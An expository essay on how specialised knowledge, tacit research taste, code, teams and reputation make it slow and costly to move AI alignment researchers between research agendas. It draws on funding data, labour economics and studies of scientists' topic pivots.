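# Specialised skills and switching costs as limits on moving alignment researchers between agendas

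## Research agendas and what it means to move effort between them

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems follow human intent, avoid harmful side effects and remain under human oversight and control. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, defines it in roughly these terms and adds that methods that work for today's models may not work for more capable ones. Researchers do not yet agree that any method will work, so the field pursues several agendas at once, each a sustained research programme with its own central question, methods and standard of progress. Funders, companies and research institutes divide money, computing power and people among these agendas and revise the division as evidence comes in.

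Suppose that a foundation funds forty researchers on agenda A. Its staff conclude that A is failing and want the same people working on agenda B within a year. The foundation can immediately redirect its unspent money and buy computing time for B, since the chips that ran A's experiments can also run B's. The researchers' knowledge of A, the software they wrote for its experiments, their teams' habits and their reputations will be harder to transfer. Some of the researchers will not want to move because they still believe in A.

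A recent grant shows the same difference in speed. In July 2026 Resolution, a nonprofit launched the month before to do theoretical and experimental alignment research, announced $160 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes the funder's chief executive calling it their biggest technical AI safety grant yet. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Hiring will take longer. In its launch post, Resolution aims for 40 to 80 full-time equivalents after two years and names a shortage of experienced researchers as one of the bottlenecks to spending money in the field. Of the $160 million, $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs.

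Funding is also growing fast. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. *AI safety funder bulletin*, whose figures are often best guesses, forecasts that the OpenAI Foundation will add $250 million in 2026, after giving nothing to the field in 2025. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

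### Five technical agendas

Any list of agendas is partly subjective. The annual survey *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) organises roughly 800 links, and its reviewers say they spent about two hours on each entry. Five agendas are enough to show the range.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Reverse engineering* describes the most ambitious version, in which researchers break a model into interacting components called circuits, state what each one computes, and test the account by checking the components' causal effects. An experiment at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a fair idea of the daily work. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) wrote 129 questions with two possible answers each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku got all of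 them right. When the researchers added a sentence announcing a harmful purpose to each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They then searched the model's internal activity for features (patterns that correspond to a concept), found one associated with refusal, and turned it down, which raised accuracy to 93%.

Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot practically check. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)* gives the example of debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. Theorists working on debate try to prove when honest arguments win, while experimentalists run debates between real models and look for cases where the judge goes wrong. Other scalable oversight researchers build working tools. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* mentions systems that review code and monitor the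 actions of AI agents.

Alignment training changes the model's behaviour directly. Anthropic's *Alignment* describes researchers developing "methods, environments, and datasets" for this training. They therefore spend much of their time building examples and practice situations, training a model on them, and checking whether the improvement carries over to situations left out of training.

People who work on evaluations measure what a model can do and what it tends to do. They write tasks, run models through them and consider whether the scores are meaningful. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* (2025) covers tests of long autonomous tasks, of knowledge relevant to biological and chemical weapons, and of a model's awareness of its own situation, which can make the results of the other tests unreliable. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI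 Safety Research Priorities*, call for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested.

Agent foundations is the most abstract of the five. Its researchers ask what a goal-directed agent is, mathematically, and what would have to be true of one for it to be safe. They work mainly on definitions and proofs, and usually have little need for a computing cluster. Progress can be hard to see from outside because choosing good definitions may be harder than proving theorems about them, as Resolution remarks of mathematics generally.

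UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists its topics roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and the distance between two topics on that list gives a first guess at how hard it would be to move between them. Moving from alignment training to evaluations looks fairly easy, while moving from agent foundations to either looks hard. This guess could be wrong, because a theorist of debate may have more in common with a complexity theorist outside alignment than with an experimentalist colleague.

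A group can also change agenda without leaving its field. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) treats applying lightweight interpretability tools to concrete safety problems as separate from full reverse engineering, an agenda with an estimated 100 to 200 FTE. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from full reverse engineering to this more applied work during 2025 (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Anthropic's team has now made a similar move, from trying to fully understand a model's mechanisms to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Both teams changed their central question and their standard of progress, so these count as changes of agenda, though they were probably much easier than a move into agent foundations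 would be.

### Research as a portfolio

A field's or funder's portfolio is the way it divides its effort among agendas. In an early statement of the idea, *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) argued that different teams should work under different assumptions because nobody knows what future AI systems will look like. Some of the research will prove useless, but at least one team is more likely to be right. On this view, an unpopular agenda can be worth pursuing because it covers an assumption that no other group covers. Krakovna gave the example of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calling its theoretical work somewhat controversial and, for this reason, quite useful.

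Spreading researchers across several agendas can raise the chance that at least one succeeds. If five agendas each have a 20% chance of success and their successes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If all five rest on the same assumption and either all succeed or all fail, the chance is still 20%. This calculation slightly overstates the benefit of diversification, because splitting a fixed staff five ways may lower each agenda's chances. OpenAI applies the same reasoning in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announces $7.5 million for a fund run by UK AISI. It wants outside researchers to do "uncorrelated" work in case today's dominant methods fail to scale.

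The word "portfolio" comes from finance, and it carries the assumption that changing an allocation costs nothing. In the simplest textbook model, an investor decides what share of wealth to put into each asset by weighing expected return against risk, and can change those shares quickly and for free. The best allocation next year therefore depends on the investor's beliefs then, not on what they own today.

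Spreading teams across assumptions helps even if nobody ever moves, so Krakovna's argument does not depend on rebalancing being easy. Difficulty in moving researchers becomes a problem when a funder plans to start with one division of effort, watch the results, and shift people towards whatever is working. That plan depends on the funder's ability to move people, which the foundation with forty researchers on agenda A was taking for granted.

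The comparison with finance has other limits. An investor can see current holdings on a statement, but according to *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, the field lacks common knowledge of who is doing what, and of which agendas people have abandoned and why. Agendas may also have different goals, whereas shares all pay out in money. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) separate three ideals called alignment: AI that reliably does its tasks, AI that does not worsen harmful social trends, and AI that does not pursue undesirable goals of its own and escape human control. These ideals can conflict. Training a model to make fewer false statements serves the first two, but someone worried about takeover may object that it makes a potentially hostile system more competent. A researcher who declines to move from one agenda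 to another may therefore be declining a change of goal as well as method.

### Fungible, liquid and transferable

People who call research effort "flexible" may mean that it is fungible, liquid or transferable. A resource is fungible if one unit substitutes for another, as one dollar does for any other. It is liquid if its holder can move it quickly at little loss, and transferable if it keeps its value in a new use. A family house is transferable if it would serve well as a doctor's office, but it is not liquid, because selling it takes months, or fungible, because no other house is quite the same.

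Money has all three properties until a funder commits it. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million for an institute meant to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. But its staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. If a funder changes its mind six months into grants like these, it can freely redirect only what it has not yet committed.

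Computing hardware is fungible within a type, since an hour on one chip replaces an hour on another of the same model. It is also liquid. A company can reorder the jobs in a queue, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* offers researchers cloud computing credits alongside grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Interpretability, alignment training and evaluations can all use the same chips, but pure theory had little use for them until AI models became able to help with proofs. Resolution now plans to buy model output for semi-automated reasoning as well as chips for small and medium-sized experiments. Access to the best models is harder to move than chips. Resolution expects that AI companies may refuse it to outside organisations that lack serious security.

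Software engineers are less interchangeable than chips, but two good engineers can often take over each other's work, and their skills transfer well between agendas. In its listing for *Researcher, Alignment Science*, OpenAI asks for excellent engineering in Python and in machine-learning frameworks such as PyTorch, and accepts experience in reinforcement learning, scalable oversight, model evaluation or "adjacent empirical ML research". OpenAI evidently thinks people can move between these areas, since it lists them as alternatives. This is evidence about hiring, not about how productive recruits are in their first year. Engineers who switch still have to learn a new codebase and a new sense of which results matter, so they are only moderately easy to move.

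Theorists are hard to move between agendas. Someone who proves theorems about debate cannot simply replace someone who studies the geometry of learning in neural networks, even if both are excellent mathematicians. General mathematical ability remains useful after a move, but a sense of which problems in one area are worth attacking may be of little use in another. Daniel Murfet, one of Resolution's founders, left a tenured post in pure mathematics to apply singular learning theory to alignment. He did change fields, but this part of alignment uses algebraic geometry, so a pure mathematician's training is clearly useful there. His case may also be unrepresentative, because launch announcements do not list mathematicians who tried something similar and gave up.

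With people, it is especially easy to confuse how quickly they can change jobs with how well their skills transfer. A theorist can join an evaluations group within days and still produce little of value for a year. A funder who only counts the researchers working on each agenda will record the move as a successful reallocation.

### Who can move what

Researchers can choose what to work on, within the limits set by their employer or grant, and they can leave. If they leave a company, they cannot take its models with them, and they usually cannot take their colleagues either.

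A team can change its research question while keeping its people, code and working relationships, as the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic did. How much freedom a team has depends on its organisation. At Resolution, the few directors who run the research areas will largely decide what their teams study, whom they hire and how they work.

An organisation decides which teams exist, how many people they can hire and how much computing power they get. Anthropic considers the allocation of computing power important enough to disclose, and includes it among the three measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Leading AI companies also control access to their own strongest models, which OpenAI points out makes some alignment research difficult to do elsewhere. But an organisation's agendas also depend partly on who is available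 to work on them. Resolution, for example, lists areas from learning theory to game theory but says its final portfolio will depend on which directors join.

Funders control money, the resource that can be moved fastest, but they are the furthest from the research itself. They can raise one grant, decline to renew another, or publish a call for proposals. They can also approach potential grantees directly, though they have to persuade them, since grantees can say no. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a placement with the funder, through the MATS research training programme, that includes talking to potential grantees "to pitch them on important neglected work".

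So the foundation cannot simply reassign its forty researchers from agenda A to agenda B. It can make B more attractive and cut A's funding, then wait to see who moves and how well they do. Before trying this, its staff would want to know how they should have divided the effort at the start if moving people later is slow and difficult. They would also want to know how soon the field could do good work on B if A employed a large part of the field.

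## What specialised researchers know, use and depend on

The forty researchers on agenda A would bring only some of their abilities to agenda B. They stand to lose their specialised research capital, which is the knowledge, judgement, tools, teams and reputation that are worth more inside one agenda than outside it. Some of this capital takes weeks to build and some takes years, and the parts that take years mostly transfer poorly.

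### Five kinds of research capital

Explicit knowledge is what a researcher could write down, such as results, definitions and standard techniques. A newcomer to an empirical agenda can learn the essentials quickly. *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (Nanda, 2025) gives a timetable for people who already know some Python and introductory machine learning. It recommends spending at most a month on the basics, including linear algebra, coding a small language model from scratch and standard ways to find which parts of a network cause a behaviour. The newcomer then spends two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, followed by research sprints of a week or two that may grow into full projects. On this schedule, serious work starts after about two months. Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is giving advice, not reporting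 how long trainees take, and considers interpretability unusually easy to learn alone. The route into agent foundations would be much longer for anyone without a mathematics degree.

A researcher who switches agendas can still use linear algebra wherever people train neural networks, but their knowledge of the literature on one technique helps only among people who still care about that technique.

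Tacit skill is harder to pass on, because researchers acquire it by trying things and seeing what happens. Nanda sorts research skills by how long this feedback takes. A researcher who writes a faulty experiment can find out within minutes or hours. It takes weeks to discover whether dropping a line of work was the right decision, and months to discover whether an idea was any good. Researchers call the slowest of these skills research taste, the intuitions for coming up with good ideas and predicting which ones will work. In *My Research Process*, Nanda compares it to a neural network that starts out badly set up and gets very little data to learn from. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, similarly writes in *Research Taste Exercises* that testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year. If each idea took four months to test, a researcher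 pursuing one at a time would get only nine results in three years.

Some of this judgement should survive a move, since someone who has learned to distrust exciting results will distrust them anywhere. But a feeling for which interpretability problems are ripe comes from watching interpretability projects succeed and fail, and there is no obvious reason it should work on debate or decision theory. Nanda also warns that novices often become convinced of a research direction before they can recognise a bad one. An established researcher who has just changed agenda may be a novice in the new area but still have an expert's confidence. A good mentor speeds up learning a great deal, so how quickly newcomers to agenda B learn depends on how many experienced people B already has.

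Code ranges from scripts that an engineer can rewrite in an afternoon to systems that a team has built up over years. Software that schedules training jobs or stores results works equally well for most empirical agendas. Interpretability researchers also have public libraries, such as TransformerLens and nnsight, for reading and changing a model's internal activity. These libraries are of no use to theorists, or to evaluators who can only send questions to a model and read the answers. Researchers who leave a company usually start again with whatever is public, because the company owns the code they used there.

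Researchers who have worked together on several projects know who on the team can fix a failing training run, who reads the theory papers and whose hunches to trust. A team that moves to a new agenda together can keep this knowledge, but some roles may no longer fit. Agent foundations, for example, has little work for a specialist in large training runs.

Established teams may also be slower to move. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed 5,359 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences between 2003 and 2012, just before deep learning came to dominate the field. They measured how closely each researcher's new papers resembled the old ones. Researchers with long-standing co-authors adapted more slowly, and so did those whose earlier work had been most successful.

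Reputation can discourage researchers from changing agendas. It takes years of published work to build, and it brings good students, invitations and replies to emails. A well-known interpretability researcher who moves into evaluations will probably still get replies, because alignment is a small field, but will not yet have shown evaluations researchers any work they would admire. Staying does not fully protect a reputation either, because expertise in a subject can lose value. Bao and colleagues found that after deep learning took off, researchers who stuck closely to their earlier subjects published more papers but ranked lower in citations. The effect on citations was small. Ten extra points of similarity to earlier work, on a 100-point scale, went with a fall of about two percentile points in citation rank.

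### General, specific and task-specific skills

The standard economic account of how skills keep or lose their value goes back to *Investment in Human Capital* (Becker, 1962), which divides on-the-job training into general and specific, though most training is a mixture of the two. General training raises a worker's productivity in many firms. For example, a machinist trained in the army can work for a steel or aircraft company. Specific training raises productivity more in the organisation that provides it than elsewhere, as with astronauts and missile crews, whose skills have little civilian use.

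The distinction also helps to explain who pays for training. Competing firms bid up the wages of people with general skills, so trainees get the benefit and pay for it by accepting lower wages while they learn. Completely specific skills earn nothing extra at other firms, so firms and workers tend to share the cost of training, and both lose if the worker leaves.

For alignment research, the distinction between general and specific training should depend on whether the skills carry over to other agendas, rather than to other employers as in Becker's account. Someone who learns interpretability at Anthropic can use it at Google DeepMind, so in Becker's terms the training is largely general, but it may still be nearly useless to an agent foundations group. An employer has only a weak incentive to pay for retraining a researcher in another agenda, since a rival could hire the researcher away.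 This matters less to a philanthropic funder, which benefits from good work on that agenda whoever employs the researcher.

Gathmann and Schönberg (2008), in *How General is Human Capital?*, moved the line from the employer to the work itself. In their account, occupations combine the same basic tasks in different proportions, and skill at a task keeps its value wherever people perform that task. A carpenter who becomes a cabinet maker keeps more skill than a carpenter who becomes a baker. The simplest version has two tasks, analytical and manual, and β is the weight of analytical tasks in an occupation. A worker who moves from an occupation with weight β to one with weight β′ keeps this share of task-specific skill:

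1 − |β − β′|

Moving from β = 0.75 to β′ = 0.5 preserves 75% of it, and moving from 1 to 0 preserves none.

This formula does not include the employer, so a researcher who does the same work for a new laboratory should lose almost nothing, while one who changes agenda within the same laboratory could lose a great deal. Even a move to similar work involves some loss, because the full model also includes skills specific to one occupation, which lose all their value when the worker leaves it.

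Gathmann and Schönberg used German surveys to describe 64 occupations by the share of workers who performed each of 19 tasks, and computed the distance between every pair. They then followed more than 100,000 workers through social security records from 1975 to 2001. Workers moved to similar occupations much more often than they would have by chance. Among graduates, wages before and after a move had a correlation of 0.35 for the most similar occupations and close to zero for the most distant. Workers who lost their jobs and found similar work took a pay cut of 12%, and the cut was almost three times as large for those who moved to very distant occupations.

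These results suggest that distance matters, but they don't show how far apart two alignment agendas are. The sample consists of men who worked in West Germany, and almost every alignment researcher would fall into one or two of the 64 occupations. The measured distance also depends on how finely the tasks are described. If the only tasks are "running experiments" and "proving theorems", then interpretability and evaluations look almost identical and the predicted loss is close to zero. The formula also gives the same loss in both directions, though a mathematician may learn to run evaluations sooner than an evaluator learns to prove theorems.

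### The burden of knowledge

Jones (2009), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, attributes narrow specialisation to the growth of knowledge. Each generation has to learn what earlier ones discovered before it can add anything, and there is more to learn as knowledge accumulates. A would-be inventor can respond by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or by learning a narrower part of the subject. Inventors who specialise in this way need collaborators for any invention that draws on several parts. If this is right, inventors should start later, specialise more and work in larger teams as time goes on.

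In records of inventors, Jones found that age at first invention rose over time, inventors became less likely to switch technical fields between patents, and their teams grew. Inventors also specialised more and worked more in teams in fields with more to learn, but their age at first invention varied little between fields. *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2008) found a similar delay among Nobel Prize winners and great inventors, who make their main contributions at older ages than their predecessors did a century ago. They have become less productive when young, in step with the rising age at which people finish doctorates, and they do not make up for it after middle age.

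The argument implies that narrow specialists have less to bring to a new agenda, and that part of their productivity comes from collaborators who would have to move too.

Alignment is young, though, so its burden should be lighter than that of physics or medicine. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Nanda attributes much of an unusually productive early career to luck and to joining interpretability when the field was tiny. Nanda says people in a fast-growing field can become some of its most experienced members extremely fast. This is more encouraging for researchers who move into a new empirical agenda, where nobody has a twenty-year lead, than for those who move into agendas that rest on older disciplines. The theory of debate draws on computational complexity, and agent foundations draws on logic, probability and decision theory, all of which had decades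 of results before anyone applied them to alignment.

A team made up only of specialists may not be the best choice. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026), which covers 49 million publications by 3 million scientists, reports that teams with a larger share of generalists produced more innovative research, even after accounting for the diversity of the team's knowledge. This correlation may exist because innovative teams attract people with broad interests. But it gives a funder some reason to doubt that deeper specialisation is always worth the loss of flexibility.

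### How physicists changed research areas

Scientists who change research area can still use what they already know. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (Gautheron, 2023) describes three ways of changing area, using terms from the study of institutions. In conversion, a scientist applies existing knowledge to a new problem. One physicist in the study, for example, began with neutrinos from exploding stars and later looked for neutrinos as a sign of dark matter. In layering, a scientist adds new concepts or methods to the old ones. In displacement, a scientist replaces one area with another and makes little use of the earlier knowledge.

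Gautheron studied 2,094 high-energy physicists who worked on theory or its observable consequences. During the period of the study, the Large Hadron Collider found only what existing theory had predicted, while experiments in astrophysics opened up new opportunities. Gautheron used a statistical model to sort the technical terms in 186,162 abstracts into research areas, and kept 15 of those areas. Two profiles for each physicist show how they divided their attention among the areas in 2000–2009 and in 2015–2019. The change score is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two profiles, so it runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete change). Someone who goes from 60% neutrinos and 40% colliders to 40% neutrinos, 30% colliders and 30% dark matter scores 0.3.

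Half of the physicists scored between 0.21 and 0.40, and larger scores were rare. Even over more than a decade, most of them kept most of their attention on the same topics.

Physicists who did move tended to go where they had least to learn. Gautheron used the observed moves to estimate the cost of switching from one area to another, then compared each cost with a "knowledge gap", the fraction of physicists with expertise in the first area who lacked it in the second. The gap accounted for 58% of the variation in cost. The method needs a starting assumption about costs, and Gautheron's lets them depend on the gap, so the true link may be weaker than the 58% suggests.

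Physicists whose knowledge covered several areas changed their research more and were more likely to leave an area entirely, while those with many collaborators changed less. Having collaborators with varied expertise made a physicist more likely to enter a new area, and collaborators mattered most for moves between distant areas. Collider specialists, who depend on very large, long-lived machines, had change scores 24% lower than everyone else. Together with age and productivity, these factors explained only 17% of the differences between individuals.

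Gautheron describes how physicists can convert, layer or displace their knowledge, but measured changes in their vocabulary and did not count how many did each. The sample also includes only physicists who published at least five papers in each period, and by 2015 their median career length was 23 years. It therefore leaves out physicists who left the field, perhaps because they could not adapt.

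The study still gives the foundation with forty researchers reason to worry about timing. The foundation wants a complete shift in one year, but experienced scientists left to themselves made partial shifts towards neighbouring topics over many years.

### What a sparse autoencoder researcher could take along

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train to express a larger model's internal activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The features are often easier to interpret than individual neurons, so researchers use them to work out what a model represents and to change its behaviour.

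The table shows what a hypothetical researcher with several years' experience training sparse autoencoders could use in three other agendas. Its entries are reasoned judgements, since nobody appears to have directly measured what researchers lose when they switch.

| What the researcher knows or owns | Alignment training | Evaluations | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear algebra and basic probability | Usable | Usable | Partly: a small share of the mathematics needed |
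| Python, PyTorch and running jobs on a cluster | Usable | Usable | Not usable, apart from occasional simulations |
| Generating prompts and grading answers with a language model | Usable | Usable | Not usable |
| Tuning an autoencoder to use few features without losing accuracy | Not usable | Not usable | Not usable |
| Testing whether a feature causes a behaviour | Partly: to find out what training changed | Partly: to check whether a model has noticed the test | Not usable |
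| Code for reading and changing internal activity | Partly | Partly, with access to the internals | Not usable |
| Trained autoencoders and labelled features for one model | Partly, while that model is in use | Partly, while that model is in use | Not usable |
| Distrust of exciting results | Usable | Usable | Usable |
| Sense of which interpretability problems are ripe | Not usable | Not usable | Not usable |
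| A team that trains and interprets autoencoders | Partly | Partly | Not usable |
| Reputation and contacts in interpretability | Partly | Partly | Partly: with funders more than collaborators |

Published material supports several of these entries. OpenAI's listing for alignment science researchers accepts any of several empirical backgrounds, which fits the "usable" entries for engineering. In one exercise in Nanda's guide, the learner has a language model write 32 happy and 32 sad prompts, uses the difference in internal activity to make another model sound happier, and has a language model grade the results. Evaluators also use language models to generate prompts and grade answers. Nanda says the right first step is often to talk to the model, and mentions a project on apparent self-preservation in leading models that needed no more complex method. Interpretability researchers who work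 this way already do some of an evaluator's job.

Interpretability tools can also help evaluators. Anthropic's researchers turned down a refusal feature and Claude's accuracy recovered, which explained a bad test score whose cause might have been unclear from the answers alone.

The same guide gives less reason to expect that researchers could move into agent foundations. Nanda tells newcomers to learn linear algebra well, pick up a few other basics such as probability and optimisation, and generally skip further mathematics unless they enjoy it. That is sensible advice for interpretability, but it leaves researchers poorly prepared to prove theorems about agents.

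The items in the table differ so much in value that counting them would not show how much a researcher loses by moving. A junior researcher may have little beyond the engineering skills and so lose little. A team leader whose value lies mainly in knowing which problems are ripe and in attracting good people to work on them would lose a lot.

### Is alignment mostly machine-learning engineering?

A sceptic could accept all this and still argue that specialisation hardly limits switching. Most empirical alignment researchers write Python, train or prompt language models and plot the results. If a newcomer can learn the basics of interpretability in a month, an experienced researcher should need even less time to learn those of another agenda, so switching would cost only a few weeks' salary. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed agenda, it similarly argued that its skills would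 carry over to more applied work.

The sceptic is largely right about alignment training, evaluations, the experimental side of scalable oversight, and applied interpretability. An engineer from any of these areas could probably run useful experiments in another within weeks, if someone else chose the experiments.

Full reverse engineering is a harder case because newcomers know the engineering but not how to judge progress. In *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, Nanda estimates that 99% of machine-learning research looks only at a model's inputs and outputs, and treats a rising score as progress. Someone who reverse-engineers networks wants to explain the score. A researcher from alignment training could run interpretability code in the first week and still need much longer to learn when to believe an explanation of a circuit. Moving from reverse engineering to alignment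 training is probably easier.

The sceptic is wrong about agent foundations and the theory of debate, where engineering is not the scarce skill. Researchers need the mathematics before they can start, and then have to learn which definitions are worth working with. They may wait years to find out whether they chose well.

Even in the empirical agendas, the sceptic conflates carrying out projects with choosing them. A month or two of training can prepare someone to carry out a project, but choosing projects takes judgement, which researchers acquire at a rate of a few lessons a year. If agenda B already has ten people who can choose projects well, each could direct four of the foundation's forty researchers, and the group might be doing useful work within months. If B has only one such person, most of the forty will have to choose their own projects in a subject they barely know. Job listings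 and training guides don't show how much worse their work would be, but the pivot penalty, the measured fall in the impact of scientists' work as it moves further from what they did before, is relevant evidence.

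## How much output falls when scientists change topic

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measured how much the impact of scientists' work falls when they change topic, mainly by counting citations across most fields of science. A funder who wants to move researchers needs to know how much of this pivot penalty is caused by the move itself. Some of it could arise because weaker researchers move more often, or because readers are slow to notice a newcomer's good work.

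### Measuring how far a scientist has moved

The journals in a paper's reference list give a rough picture of the knowledge behind it. Hill and colleagues counted how often a new paper cited each journal, did the same for everything its author had published in the previous three years, and compared the two lists. If **a** is the list of counts for the earlier work and **b** the list for the new paper, the size of the pivot is one minus their cosine similarity:

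pivot size = 1 − (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

**a** · **b** is the sum, over all journals, of the product of the two counts for each journal. |**a**| is the square root of the sum of the squared counts. A pivot of 0 means the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions, and a pivot of 1 means the two lists have no journal in common.

Suppose a scientist's earlier papers cite journal A 40 times and journal B 30 times, while the new paper cites B 15 times and C 20 times. Only B appears in both lists, so **a** · **b** is 30 × 15 = 450. The two vectors have lengths 50 and 25, so the similarity is 450 / (50 × 25) = 0.36 and the pivot is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. If the new paper had cited A 20 times and B 15 times, the pivot would have been 0.

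Three researchers who wrote about COVID-19 in 2020 illustrate pivots of different sizes. One had worked mainly on the statistics of crime and wrote about forecasting the epidemic, a pivot of 0.95. Another moved from vaccines and immunity for HIV and influenza to a vaccine for the new virus, a pivot of 0.51. The third had studied a related coronavirus in camels and viruses in bats, and wrote about isolating the new virus, a pivot of 0.18.

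Because there are more than 40,000 journals, even scientists who stay in their field usually have pivot scores well above 0. When science is divided into 22 broad fields, the average pivot score is about 0.5 for a paper in a field familiar to its author and about 0.7 for a paper in a new one.

### The size of the penalty

Hill and colleagues applied this measure to 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015, averaging the pivot sizes of the co-authors on each paper. They counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. They sorted the papers by pivot size into 20 equal groups and found that 7.4% of papers were hits in the group with the smallest pivots, compared with 2.2% in the group with the largest.

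The result holds for average citations as well as for the most successful papers. The lowest-pivot papers averaged about 30% more citations than the norm for their field and year, while the highest-pivot papers averaged about 55% fewer. The relationship between pivot size and citations was negative in 93.5% of the 153 fields with enough papers to test, and it had grown steeper over time in 88.2% of fields.

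Inventors face a similar penalty. Hill and colleagues measured pivots in 1.72 million US patents granted between 1980 and 2015, using the technology classes of earlier patents in place of journals. Larger pivots again went with fewer highly cited patents. Among patents owned by listed companies, those with larger pivots were also worth less, judging by the move in the company's share price on the day of the grant.

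Counting only published papers understates the loss. Of roughly a million preprints released between 2015 and 2018, nearly all of those with the smallest pivots were published, but only about two-thirds of those with the largest pivots were published within five years. If 2.2% of the published papers in the largest-pivot group become hits, the rate for all manuscripts in that group, including unpublished ones, is closer to 1.5%.

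The penalty shrinks when each scientist's papers are compared only with that scientist's other papers. In a sample from 2005 to 2010, going from a pivot of 0 to a pivot of 1 went with a fall of 7.5 percentage points in the chance of a hit across all authors, but 4.1 points within one author's work. In a sample of papers from 2010, the corresponding falls were 7.8 and 5.3 points. (Both samples count a paper once for each author, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 7.4% and 2.2%.)

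The difference arises because scientists who make large pivots write papers that have less impact on average anyway. They may have fewer resources, less prestigious employers or less talent. Comparing each scientist's papers with one another removes the effect of any such trait that stays constant, which shrinks the penalty by between a third and a little under a half. That range may slightly overstate the role of these traits, because reference lists measure topic imprecisely, and imprecision weakens a comparison between one person's similar papers more than a comparison across all of science.

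### Retractions and failed replications

Even when scientists are compared with their own earlier work, their reason for changing topic may also explain why their later papers were weaker. For example, someone who has run out of ideas might change topic, but would have done badly either way. Hill and colleagues therefore looked for events that pushed scientists to change topic at a time they had not chosen.

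When a journal retracts a paper, people who were building on it have a reason to work on something else. Hill and colleagues identified 13,455 retractions and 164,988 authors who had cited one of the papers before its retraction. They left out the retracted papers' authors, whose careers could suffer for other reasons. They compared this group with 162,793 authors who had cited other papers from the same journal and year, matched on how many papers they had published and how quickly.

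After a retraction, the exposed authors' average pivot rose by 0.025 relative to the comparison group, and their hit rate fell by 0.4 percentage points. Authors who had cited the retracted paper more than once had relied on it more heavily, so they had more reason to change topic. Their average pivot rose by 0.037, and their hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points.

These changes are small, but so was the average shift in topic that preceded them. Dividing the changes by the shift implies that a full pivot from 0 to 1 would lower the chance of a hit by 16 to 19 percentage points, at least three times the penalty within authors' ordinary work. This figure is questionable because it extrapolates from a shift of a few hundredths to the whole scale. The calculation is also based on the assumption that retractions reduced impact only by making people change topic. A retraction could also make readers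 avoid the whole subject, which would reduce citations even for authors who did not change topic.

Hill and colleagues point out that retractions may also bias the estimate in the other direction, by reducing citations to the exposed authors' earlier papers and so making the later decline look smaller than it was. When they counted only the citations that papers received in their first two years, which should limit this problem, the hit rate fell by 0.7 points for all exposed authors and 1.1 points for those who had cited the retracted paper repeatedly.

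A smaller test in psychology gives more reason to doubt the large estimate. In 2015 a project tried to replicate 100 findings published in 2008, and 64 failed. Hill and colleagues followed 843 psychologists who had repeatedly cited one of the failed findings. Their average pivot rose by only 0.014, but their hit rate fell by 1.5 percentage points. Dividing the fall by the rise, as before, implies that a full pivot would lower the chance of a hit by more than 100 points, which is impossible. The estimate is very imprecise, so chance may explain it. The failed replications may also have damaged these psychologists' later work directly, whether or not they changed topic.

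The retraction study also doesn't show how the exposed authors would have done if they had ignored the retraction and carried on. It compares them only with authors in subjects without a retraction, who didn't have to reconsider their work. The exposed authors might have done even worse by carrying on. The foundation with forty researchers would want to know this, because if agenda A is failing, carrying on is the alternative to moving.

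### The rush into COVID-19 research

Unlike retractions, which push scientists away from a subject, the pandemic drew them towards one. By May 2020, 4.5% of all new scientific papers were about COVID-19. Hill and colleagues searched titles and abstracts and found 95,500 such papers from that year. The papers were too recent to have gathered many citations, so the researchers judged each one by the share of its journal's papers from 2000 to 2019 that had become hits.

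COVID-19 papers appeared in higher-impact journals than other papers by scientists who had moved a similar distance from their earlier work. But scientists who wrote about COVID-19 had also moved unusually far, and the penalty for doing so mostly offset this advantage, leaving those who had moved furthest with the smallest gain.

This is hard to explain by weak researchers leaving their own fields. In 83% of fields, researchers who wrote about COVID-19 had stronger citation records than colleagues who did not, and in 82% they were further into their careers. However, they chose to move, so the pandemic is weaker evidence about cause than the retractions are. Journal placement is also a questionable measure for 2020, because editors were rushing to publish on the pandemic.

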